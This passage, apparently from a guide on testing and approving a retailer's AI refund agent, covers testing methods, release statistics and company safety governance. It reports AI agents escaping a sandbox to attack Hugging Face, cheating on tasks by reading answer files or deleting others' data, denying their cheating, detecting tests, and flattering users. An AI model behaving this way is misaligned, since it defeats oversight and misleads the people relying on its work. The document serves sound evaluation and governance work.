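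The simulation also needs a closed network. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents in a British safety evaluation also took unauthorised actions online. A refund agent is much less likely to break out, but a test that accidentally emailed real customers would still do harm.

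Testers can check the policy gate without using the model. A script can send it refund requests for $99.99, $100 and $100.01, and requests with expired approvals or someone else's order. These checks take little computing power, and an ordinary program usually gives the same answer each time, so testers can cover dangerous proposals that the model might make only once in a million conversations.

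### Breaking the tools and stopping the agent

The agencies also recommend chaos testing, in which testers deliberately cause faults. The most useful fault for the refund agent is the late reply from the payment system identified in the hazard analysis. Testers should also make the order database return an empty record, let a credential expire halfway through a refund, and switch off the policy gate to check that no refund goes through without it.

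Testing an agent only when everything works can miss misbehavior as well as technical errors. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, notes that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

Testers need to try an agent's stop control while the agent is under load. OpenAI advises that suspending an agent should block new credentials, end its current tasks and sessions, and alert the systems it uses. It also advises checking that credentials issued earlier, and work the agent has handed to other agents, are contained. Testers could start 50 refunds and one bulk refund, revoke the agent's access halfway through, and count the payments that still go out. If the payment system has already queued 150 of the 200 refunds in a batch, revoking the agent's credential may not stop them.

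Rollback returns an agent to its previous version but does not recover money the agent has already paid out. To test it, staff restore the previous manifest and rerun part of the test suite. They should also check the agent's memory, since a planted note could survive the change of version.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose testers run 300 conversations and see no harmful action. If the true rate of harmful actions is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

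(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01, or 1%

For *n* clean runs, 3/*n* gives nearly the same answer, and statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound | Harmful actions in 10,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The true rate may be far below 1%, but 300 clean runs are too few to show that. At 5,000 refunds a month, the retailer could see 100 harmful actions in its first two months. The design review's figure of 30,000 clean bulk refunds comes from the same formula, and a single error among them would raise the number required to about 47,000.

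Success rates shrink in a similar way over long jobs. An agent recalling 4,000 orders in batches of 200 would have to complete twenty batches. If it completes each one correctly 98% of the time, its chance of completing all twenty correctly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. To raise that chance to 98%, it would need a success rate of about 99.9% on each batch.

### When runs are not independent

All these figures assume that each run succeeds or fails independently of the others. That assumption fails if the agent reads a recall notice once and builds all twenty batches from that reading. The batches would then be either all right or all wrong, and the chance of a perfect recall would be closer to 98% than 67%.

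*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how failures cluster. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions were arranged in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The paper used those answers to estimate how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a group four times. The last column below shows what that figure would be if every answer were independent and equally likely to be right.

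| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 | All 16, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The models were consistent more often than they would have been if their attempts were independent, because they kept failing the same questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times, so the researchers learned very little from repeating a question. They learned more from changing the wording or the picture. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the models had little trouble with the other three.

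These rates don't carry over to the refund agent, because the questions involved no tools or long conversations, and Kelly and colleagues chose ones that earlier models had sometimes got wrong. But 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters if customers will send photographs of cracked kettles. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on all 16 fell from 92.4% to 74.3% at low reasoning effort, so testers should use the setting that customers will get.

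Clustering makes a clean test weaker evidence. If testers run each of 30 conversations ten times, they have 300 runs but perhaps far fewer independent ones. A standard correction is

effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

where *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of repeats per conversation and *r* is the correlation between repeats. If repeats always agree, *r* is 1 and the 300 runs are worth only 30, so the upper bound is 9.5% instead of 1%. If *r* is 0.5, they are worth about 55 and the bound is about 5%. The retailer learns more from 300 different conversations, with a few repeated to measure consistency.

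Runs can also affect one another. A refund left in the test database may make the next request look like a duplicate, so testers should reset the data and the agent's memory before each run. Attackers are a worse problem because they reuse any phrase that works, so the agent's failure rate against them could be close to 100%, whatever its average in testing.

### Writing the criteria before the tests

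The retailer should decide what counts as a pass before it sees any results. With the holiday season approaching, a team that has just scored 96% will find it easy to argue that 96% is enough. For the refund agent, the criteria might look like this:

| Measure | Threshold | Number of runs | If the agent fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision or amount on a single refund | At most 12 | 2,000 ordinary conversations | Fix it and retest on new conversations |
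| Harmful action that takes effect | None | 3,000 conversations, ordinary and hostile | No release |
| Harmful proposal after a planted instruction | At most 6 | 300 different attacks | Remove the source of untrusted text or change the model |
| Second payment after a late reply | None | 300 interrupted refunds | Staff issue all refunds |
| Bulk refund that includes an order outside the recall | None | 300 different recall notices | Release without the bulk-refund tool |
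| Payment more than 60 seconds after a stop | None | 20 drills under load | No release |
| Return to the previous version | Within 15 minutes | 5 drills | No release |

The first threshold comes from the same kind of calculation as before. If an agent makes no more than 12 errors in 2,000 independent runs, the retailer can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 1%. But an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would fail this test about one time in five. Allowing up to 29 errors in 4,000 runs would give the retailer the same confidence, and such an agent would fail only about 2% of the time.

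Even if a test finds no failures, the true failure rate may be above zero. Three thousand clean conversations are still consistent with a rate of 0.1%, or five harmful actions a month. Three hundred clean recalls are consistent with a rate of 1%, which is one reason to keep the $8,000 cap and finance's approval even after a perfect result. There are too few drills to estimate a rate precisely, but they can reveal a stop control that doesn't work.

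The criteria should also limit retries. An agent that does harm in 1% of conversations has about a 5% chance of completing 300 without doing any. If the team makes ten revisions that don't help and runs 300 new conversations after each, it has about a 40% chance of getting at least one set with no harm. The evidence file should therefore include every attempt, with the reason for each retest.

### How current models compare

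The security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating means taking a shortcut that appears to complete the task but defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary. Faisal describes a scenario in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using. The benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The score is the average share of runs in which the agent cheated.

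| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon may be partly due to chance, but its lead over Grok 4.7 is not.

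The models rank differently on prompt injection. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives Gray Swan's figures for the chance that at least one of 15 attacks succeeds. The chance was 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's Claude models close behind, compared with 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A retailer that chose its model by the cheating score alone could miss a vulnerability to prompt injection, which matters more for an agent that reads strangers' messages.

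Test results depend heavily on the number of attempts. If the 15 attacks on Nemotron had equal and independent chances, each would succeed only about 17% of the time, so a test with one attempt would make the model look much safer. Even if only 2.3% of customers who tried 15 attacks succeeded, about 23 in a thousand would get through. The model's resistance therefore can't replace a refund tool that pays only to the original card.

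Gray Swan pays for its own public tests, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The tests run in environments that differ from the retailer's and do not include the retailer's policy gate. The scores are a good basis for a shortlist, but the retailer then has to test its own agent.

### Passing a test by cheating

Cheating also inflates success rates. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports tests of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which the model must find a hidden string called a flag. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average but solved only 26.1% of the tasks legitimately. In the other passes, they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the test's own files. Telling the models not to cheat helped. The strictest prompt cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more under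 it.

NIST's testing centre had earlier found far fewer cases of cheating on tasks from the same benchmark, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. It counted only cases where the agent found the answer online, which may explain some of the difference, and it tested older models. Researchers in both studies found the cheating by examining records of what the agents did.

Asking an agent whether it cheated on a test is an unreliable way to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

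A refund agent could cheat by closing complaints without resolving them, or by refunding everyone so that customers stop complaining. Testers should score it from payment records and warehouse data, and ignore its statement that the case is resolved. They should read a sample of passes as well as the failures.

### Models that recognise a test

A test is misleading if the model detects it and behaves differently. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 records of conversations and agent sessions into tests and real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best.

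Ordinary tests may be even easier to recognise. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own sessions, it labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of those from standard tests and 5.4% of real conversations. It seemed to recognise the tests from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

Evidence is mixed on whether models that can recognise a test when asked also act on that recognition. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which models that reasoned about being tested took fewer covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested in open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. The effect probably depends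 on the model and on whether it has an incentive to cheat or misbehave. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said so often that it was being tested.

Developers can check for the problem by comparing how often a model mentions being tested during evaluations with how often it does so in live use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports similar rates, except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate is only mildly reassuring.

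The retailer can remove the obvious signs of a test by giving its invented customers ordinary names, untidy order histories and spelling mistakes. The policy gate doesn't have this problem because it is ordinary software, which applies the $100 limit the same way whether or not the model treats the situation as a test.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can build realistic tests from customers' past conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the rate after release, then compared the forecast with what happened. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

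The replays correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time when a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. On the types where they could be compared with a standard test made of difficult prompts, the replays were right 92% of the time and the standard test 54%. The new model classified replays as tests about as rarely as it did real conversations.

The forecasts were less impressive when little had changed. For GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. The worst forecast was for how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the test and live systems, rather than from out-of-date conversations.

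Agents are harder to replay because their tools change things. A new refund agent might look up an order that the old one never opened, and the record may have changed since. OpenAI's researchers had another model imitate the tools in about 120,000 internal coding sessions. At first, a judge model picked the simulated session as the real one only 11.6% of the time. That rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, after the imitator was given the original session, a copy of the code from the right date, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 was both imitator and judge, so it may have missed its own errors.

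The retailer's tools are simple enough to copy directly. The retailer could restore last November's order database, replay that month's complaints and compare the agent's refunds with those its staff issued. Where they differ, somebody has to judge which decision was right, because staff make mistakes too. Replays also can't show how a customer would have answered the new agent, so testers still need conversations in which a person or another model plays the customer.

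Replaying past conversations will miss most rare disasters. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Last year's complaints also contain no attacks on tools introduced since then. Testers need to write their own hostile cases, and the retailer still needs to limit the damage from failures that nobody has seen.

### Who should run the tests

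A product team that sees the test conversations will tune the agent to those conversations. If the agent mishandles a cracked kettle, an engineer may add a line about kettles to the prompt, and the score will rise even if the agent handles cracked teapots no better. Public tests have the same weakness, so Gray Swan keeps its test items private, and Kelly and colleagues held back 432 of their 544 questions.

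The retailer can give the product team one set of test conversations for daily work and reserve another for the release decision. Testers who do not report to the product team should write the second set and keep it from that team. They could report to the finance director or the head of security, who will be accountable for the losses. This applies separation of duties to testing, although there is little direct evidence on how much it improves results.

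Outside testers are somewhat more independent, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its co-authors recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with privileged access. But a testing company that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient, and it will know less about how customers cheat on refunds than the retailer's fraud team. For a first release, the fraud team may be the better choice, provided the product team cannot edit its report or drop tests the agent failed.

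## Who approves a release

The test results show how often the refund agent fails, but somebody must decide whether that failure rate is acceptable. One retailer might accept 25 wrong refunds a month to get faster service, while another with thinner margins might refuse. The person who decides should be accountable for the losses as well as the benefits.

### Four roles

| Role | At the retailer | May decide | May not decide |
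|---|---|---|---|
| Product team | The support team's product lead | What to propose, and when to withdraw it | Whether its own agent goes live |
| Security team | The head of security, with the fraud team | What to test, and whether to object | Whether the business should accept a risk |
| Executive | The chief operating officer | Whether to give, refuse or withdraw sign-off | What counts as a pass, once the results are in |
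| Audit | An internal auditor who reports to the board | Which releases to inspect | Whether a release goes ahead |

The product team knows the agent best, but it has the most to gain from a launch. The security team will take the blame for a theft but get no credit for strong holiday sales, so it has little reason to accept any risk. The chief operating officer answers for both sales and losses and is better placed to weigh them.

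At the design review, the retailer gave each risk an owner, such as the finance director for bulk refunds. These owners check that they have received the evidence they asked for. The chief operating officer then accepts the residual risk as a whole, because several tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one.

Auditors do not approve releases, because they would then be checking their own work. An auditor might pick ten past releases and, for each, compare the version that ran in production with the version the executive signed. If they differ, the process has failed, even if the agent is working well.

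A company with five employees can't fill four separate roles, but it can still have someone other than the agent's builder sign the release, which is the most important separation.

### Authority on paper and in practice

An organisation chart may not show who actually decides. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (Shariff, 2026) discusses an example from earlier research in which a treasurer needs a department head's consent to pay invoices above $500. Even if the policy is clear, the payment software might not enforce it, or the department head might approve everything. Shariff argues that human judgement has made up for such gaps, and that agents remove this protection.

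He proposes measuring the gap by comparing decision logs with the written rules, mapping who influences whom, and interviewing staff. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm the result, since each group can spot errors that the others cannot. Nobody has tested the method yet.

The retailer can start with a simpler check of who can edit the policy gate's rules. If one engineer can raise the refund limit from $100 to $500 alone, that engineer is in practice the release authority for the change. Shariff similarly argues that, with agents in general, power moves to whoever controls their goals and permissions.

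### Advice, veto and joint decisions

The retailer also has to decide how much weight a security objection carries. It has three main options.

**Security advises.** The head of security gives an opinion and the executive decides. This is fast and makes clear who is responsible. It fails when a launch date matters more to the executive than a risk that may never materialise. Advisers who are repeatedly overruled may also soften their objections or stop raising them.

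**Security can veto.** No release goes ahead until the head of security agrees. This gives the product team a reason to involve security early, because a late refusal would waste months of work. But delays have little effect on the head of security, who may therefore refuse too often. Product teams may respond by splitting a large change into small ones that don't need approval, or by describing a new tool as a minor update.

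**A joint board** of product, security and finance votes on the release. The board may notice problems that one person would miss, but its members have to find a time to meet, and each can assume that another has read the evidence carefully. No one member is responsible for accepting the risk of a serious error, such as the agent refunding a month of sales.

A calculation shows the tradeoff between safety and delay under these options. Suppose one proposed release in ten is bad, and each reviewer objects to 60% of bad releases and 10% of good ones. An executive who receives advice follows half the objections. A board of three can decide by majority or give each member a veto. If each member has a veto and they judge independently, the board approves a bad release only when all three miss the problem, which has a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%. It holds up a good release whenever at least one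 member objects, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%.

The last two columns give the average cost per proposed release, assuming that holding up a good release costs $20,000.

| Arrangement | Bad releases that go ahead | Good releases held up | Cost if a bad release loses $200,000 | Cost if a bad release loses $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security advises | 70% | 5% | $14,900 | $1,250 |
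| Security can veto | 40% | 10% | $9,800 | $2,000 |
| Board, majority vote | 35.2% | 2.8% | $7,544 | $680 |
| Board, each member has a veto | 6.4% | 27.1% | $6,158 | $4,910 |

Requiring three vetoes works best when a bad release would do a lot of damage, but is by far the worst arrangement when it wouldn't, so it makes little sense to use one arrangement for every release. Several vetoes might be justified for adding the bulk-refund tool, but not for rewording the agent's greeting.

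The board probably looks better here than it would in practice, because members who read the same evidence file may all miss the same problem. The table also leaves out the time the board spends.

For the refund agent, the retailer could let the chief operating officer decide on single refunds after consulting security, and give security and finance each a veto over bulk refunds. The chief operating officer would still sign off on bulk refunds, so one person would remain accountable for the risk.

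### The sign-off record

The executive's decision has to be specific enough that someone else can later tell whether the agent is still within it. The retailer's record might look like this:

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Version | Manifest 14, with the model, prompt, tools, memory settings and gate rules that testers used |
| Allowed | Refunds up to $100, within a daily total of $10,000; larger refunds with a supervisor's approval; typed English messages only |
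| Excluded | Bulk refunds, photographs and other languages |
| Evidence | 9 wrong refunds in 2,000 ordinary conversations; no harmful action took effect in 3,000; 4 harmful proposals in 300 attacks, all blocked by the gate; 1 faulty filter in 300 recall notices |
| Residual risk | Up to 40 wrong refunds a month, costing $1,600; up to 5 harmful actions a month, such as emailing private details to the wrong customer; up to $10,000 a day in unapproved refunds if many errors share a cause |
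| Conditions | The fraud team checks 100 refunds a week; an outside firm attacks the agent and reports by 30 November |
| Objection | The head of security wanted the outside test before release, because the retailer's own staff wrote all 300 attacks |
| Answer | Refunds go only to the original card and the daily total limits the loss, so the release can go ahead during the outside test |
| Expiry | 31 January, or earlier if anyone changes a part listed in the manifest, if more than 1% of a month's checked refunds are wrong, or if the outside report is late |
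| Signed | R. Osei, chief operating officer, 2 November |

The single faulty filter keeps the bulk-refund tool out of this release, under the criteria that the retailer set before testing.

The estimate of 40 wrong refunds is cautious because it uses the 95% upper bound on the error rate, about 0.8%, instead of the observed rate of 0.45% (nine errors in 2,000 conversations). The figure of five harmful actions is also an upper bound.

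OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks from its models, requires a similar document called a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways severe harm could occur and the safeguards against each, and covers how well the safeguards work, the residual risk and any notable limitations in the evidence. A retailer could easily omit the limitations, since an executive may find it easier to sign a document that doesn't mention them.

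The record should include the objection even though the executive overruled it. The executive has to answer it before signing, and if an attack succeeds in December, investigators can see what the retailer knew. Security might object to everything to protect itself. The retailer can discourage this by requiring security to state what evidence or change would resolve each objection, as the head of security did by asking for an outside test.

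An expiry date on a sign-off forces someone to review the agent again even if nothing has obviously gone wrong. Without one, a sign-off given for a quiet November might still be in force two years later, when the shop sells different products and faces new kinds of fraud.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI has published its own decision process in some detail. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a release goes through these steps:

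1. Staff test the model for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. They put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has reached a threshold. "High" means that it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" that it creates a new one.
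3. For a model above a threshold, the group reads the Safeguards Report. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend further safeguards or a narrower release.
4. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk.
5. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

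OpenAI has an advisory group with a board above it. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can reappoint members, so a member who wants another term has some reason not to object too often. The leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster".

The arrangement still has advantages over an informal one. OpenAI documents the group's reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of its recommendation, so a chief executive who ignored a warning would leave evidence of it. The arrangement also makes clear who accepted the risk. Its weakest part is the timing of the board's review, because the framework does not require the committee to approve a release beforehand. Reversing the decision later could withdraw an agent but not undo what it had already done.

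The framework applies to agents that only OpenAI's staff use if they substantially advance what AI can do. That is sensible, since an agent with access to a company's systems can do harm before any customer sees it. But the framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The refund agent could bankrupt the retailer and still fall far short of that threshold, so the retailer can use the framework's structure but would need to set lower limits.

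In May 2026, OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets a California law and the EU's code of practice. The framework applies to smaller disasters, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI has to write down why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. These conditions serve the same purpose as the retailer's early-expiry conditions.

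For its most capable models, OpenAI also checks every six months whether its report needs updating. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for EU purposes. Several officials, including the chief information security officer and the general counsel, can propose changes to the framework. The new framework leaves the final decision on a release with the same person, because it refers readers on that question to the older document, which OpenAI (2026) still described as the "foundation" of its approach.

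The process had a serious test in August 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Eleven days later, OpenAI said it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and was preparing a new version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). By 1 September, it had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

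This is evidence that an advisory process can slow a company down. It is hard to tell how much the framework contributed, because OpenAI's agents had also recently attacked Hugging Face, which would have been a reason to pause under any rules. OpenAI did not say who made the August decision.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

A written process depends on the people who supply its evidence. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and added OpenAI's denial on 18 August. A spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and explained that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi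 Jain, the head of safety.

The two sides agree that senior staff in existing teams now handle subjects such as biological risk and cybersecurity. OpenAI reorganised ahead of an expected stock-market listing and describes the change as streamlining. The dispute is mostly about whether a team still exists if its work is spread across other teams.

Specialists who sit with the engineers can learn about a problem sooner, while warnings sent to a central team may be filed and forgotten. But specialists within a product group may find it harder to tell that group to stop. Separate teams might also miss a risk that combines two subjects, such as an agent using a cyberattack to obtain biological data. Jain can combine the teams' reports if the research leaders tell her about their problems.

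Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that OpenAI's head of safety was leaving that summer, and that the role would be replaced by that of an executive in charge of both research and safety. An executive who runs both can settle disputes between them quickly. But that person has to both produce new models and judge whether they are safe, and may settle a dispute before the chief executive hears of it.

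The reorganisation did not change who formally advises on releases, because the Safety Advisory Group is a separate body, but it may have affected the quality of what the group receives. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists the Head of Preparedness among those who can propose changes to the framework. TNW reports that Dylan Scandinaro, who led the team, has moved to work on self-improving AI. One of the framework's safeguards may therefore depend on a vacant post.

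### Vetoes and written dissent

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power.

Under OpenAI's training safety guidelines, someone looks for weaknesses in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, including a research head or vice president, the safety lead and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes this process and adds that auditors should have enough access to verify the case. Both this report and 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026)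 state that leaders responsible for a run would be held accountable for its safety in their performance reviews.

OpenAI said it was still putting the guidelines into practice, and they cover only training runs. On paper, its safety lead could therefore stop a model's training but not its release. That is odd, though training itself has become dangerous now that agents can act on outside systems before release.

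The dissent report is the part most worth copying. A junior tester may hesitate to tell a chief operating officer that a popular project isn't ready. If the retailer assigns that tester to write the case against release, raising problems becomes part of the job. But assigned critics may produce routine objections that everybody learns to ignore.

Whether staff voice objections also depends on how a company treats people who disagree. In October 2026, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the Safety Advisory Group and two other oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that their dismissal left former colleagues afraid to speak and unsure of the rules. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases. The letter gives only the researchers' side, so it can't show whether the dismissals were justified. Either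 way, unclear rules could discourage objections, and an approval process would then record agreement that doesn't exist. The retailer could let staff send objections directly to the auditor, who doesn't depend on the launch or on the chief operating officer.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own policies for models that could cause catastrophic harm. Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on whether a model needs stronger safeguards and whether Anthropic can deploy it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, are told of the decisions and can question them. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so some of these roles may have changed.

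Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model that has reached a critical capability level can become generally available only after the appropriate governance body finds its safety case adequate. The previous version named several possible bodies, including the company's AGI Safety Council.

| Company | Who decides | Main check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
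| OpenAI | The chief executive or a designated person | Written advice from the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse a decision | Leadership appoints its own advisers |
| Anthropic (2025 version) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A second person has to agree | The second person may also run research |
| Google DeepMind (2025 version) | A governance body | Members can question one another | No named person accepts the risk |

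Anthropic's arrangement is the closest to a veto, since two people have to approve. How much protection that provides depends on who they are. In October 2024, Anthropic gave the officer's role to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. He was well qualified to understand the evidence, but he had a stake in the research he was judging.

Google DeepMind's arrangement is the hardest to assess from outside because the public framework doesn't include how council members vote or what happens when they disagree. A council may well be more cautious than a single executive, but no public evidence shows which of the three arrangements produces safer releases. Companies seldom disclose the releases they refused, and catastrophes are too rare to allow a comparison.

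### The GPT-4o release

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later and, on 2 May, published an unusually frank account of the decision to release it.

OpenAI's usual tests had looked good, and people seemed to like the new version in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery that could have confirmed or dismissed their impression. It relied on the favourable figures over the testers' vague worry, and later called this the wrong decision.

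The figures were misleading because the fault improved them. People tend to enjoy flattery, at least for a while, so a more flattering model can score higher with users. The refund agent could fail in the same way. If it starts paying doubtful claims, customers will rate it higher, complaints will fall and cases will close faster. The only warning might come from a fraud investigator who thinks the agent has become too generous.

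OpenAI then said it would explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch. It would block launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even if it couldn't measure them precisely or user trials looked good. It also planned to test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on checks and add an optional early trial with volunteers.

These changes give testers' impressions more weight, which seems right. But the case was chosen because the testers turned out to be correct, and OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about releases that caused no trouble. If they object to half of all good releases, blocking every release they dislike would be very wasteful. A better rule is to investigate briefly when a tester has a doubt they can't explain. At the retailer, the fraud team could spend two days comparing 200 of the agent's refunds with the warehouse records.

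OpenAI had published the current version of its *Preparedness Framework* ten days earlier, but the framework would not have caught this problem because flattery fell well below its threshold for severe harm. Ordinary product decisions therefore need a release authority too.

### Whether outside approval makes software safer

Many software engineers would object to much of this process because they think approval by people outside the team slows the work down without preventing failures. Some evidence from DORA, a research programme on software delivery that is now part of Google, supports this view.

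DORA surveys people who work in software about their team's practices and results. By 2019 it had collected more than 31,000 responses over six years. It measures how often a team releases changes, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes cause a failure, and how quickly the team recovers from one. Researchers look for statistical links between these results and practices such as outside approval.

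*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reported that teams needing approval from an outside manager or board delivered changes more slowly and took longer to recover, and that their changes failed about as often as other teams'. Teams that used peer review, or had no approval process at all, performed better. DORA's 2019 report found that organisations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times as likely to be low performers, and found no evidence that such approval reduced failures.

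Two things may explain this. An outside board may see dozens of changes in one meeting and know little about any of them. Waiting for approval also makes releases bigger. If the refund agent's team changes the prompt every week but the board meets once a month, four changes go live together, and it is harder to tell which one caused a fault.

The survey answers are self-reported and show only a correlation. Organisations may add approval boards because their systems are old, fragile or dangerous, and those systems would be slow to change anyway. In that case, the boards might be preventing failures that would have made these organisations look worse than average. The results also predate agents that can spend money or delete data. In a failure rate, a broken web page and a month of sales refunded by mistake each count as one failure, although the retailer can repair only the web page by restoring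 the old version.

Forsgren and colleagues found that requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no link with delivery performance. This less famous finding fits the refund agent better. It suggests that a retailer can send a few dangerous releases to an executive without slowing down the rest, which agrees with the earlier cost table.

A team can remove the outside board and still keep the separation of duties. Forsgren and colleagues recommend that somebody other than the author review each change, and that only an automated system be able to put it into production. The author then can't approve a change alone, and the system records who approved it. For the refund agent, a second engineer could approve a new greeting. The system would then run the test suite and release the greeting only if the tests passed.

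Two engineers on the same team share a deadline and probably the same assumptions, which weakens peer review. They may also have one agent write the change and another review it, leaving no person who understands it. The retailer should limit peer review to changes that cannot widen the agent's access. A new tool, a higher limit, a different model or a looser gate rule should go to the chief operating officer for approval.

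### Amazon's retail outages

Amazon faced this choice in March 2026, after four serious incidents hit its retail website in one week. One left shoppers unable to check out or see account details and prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes conflicting accounts of the cause and the response.

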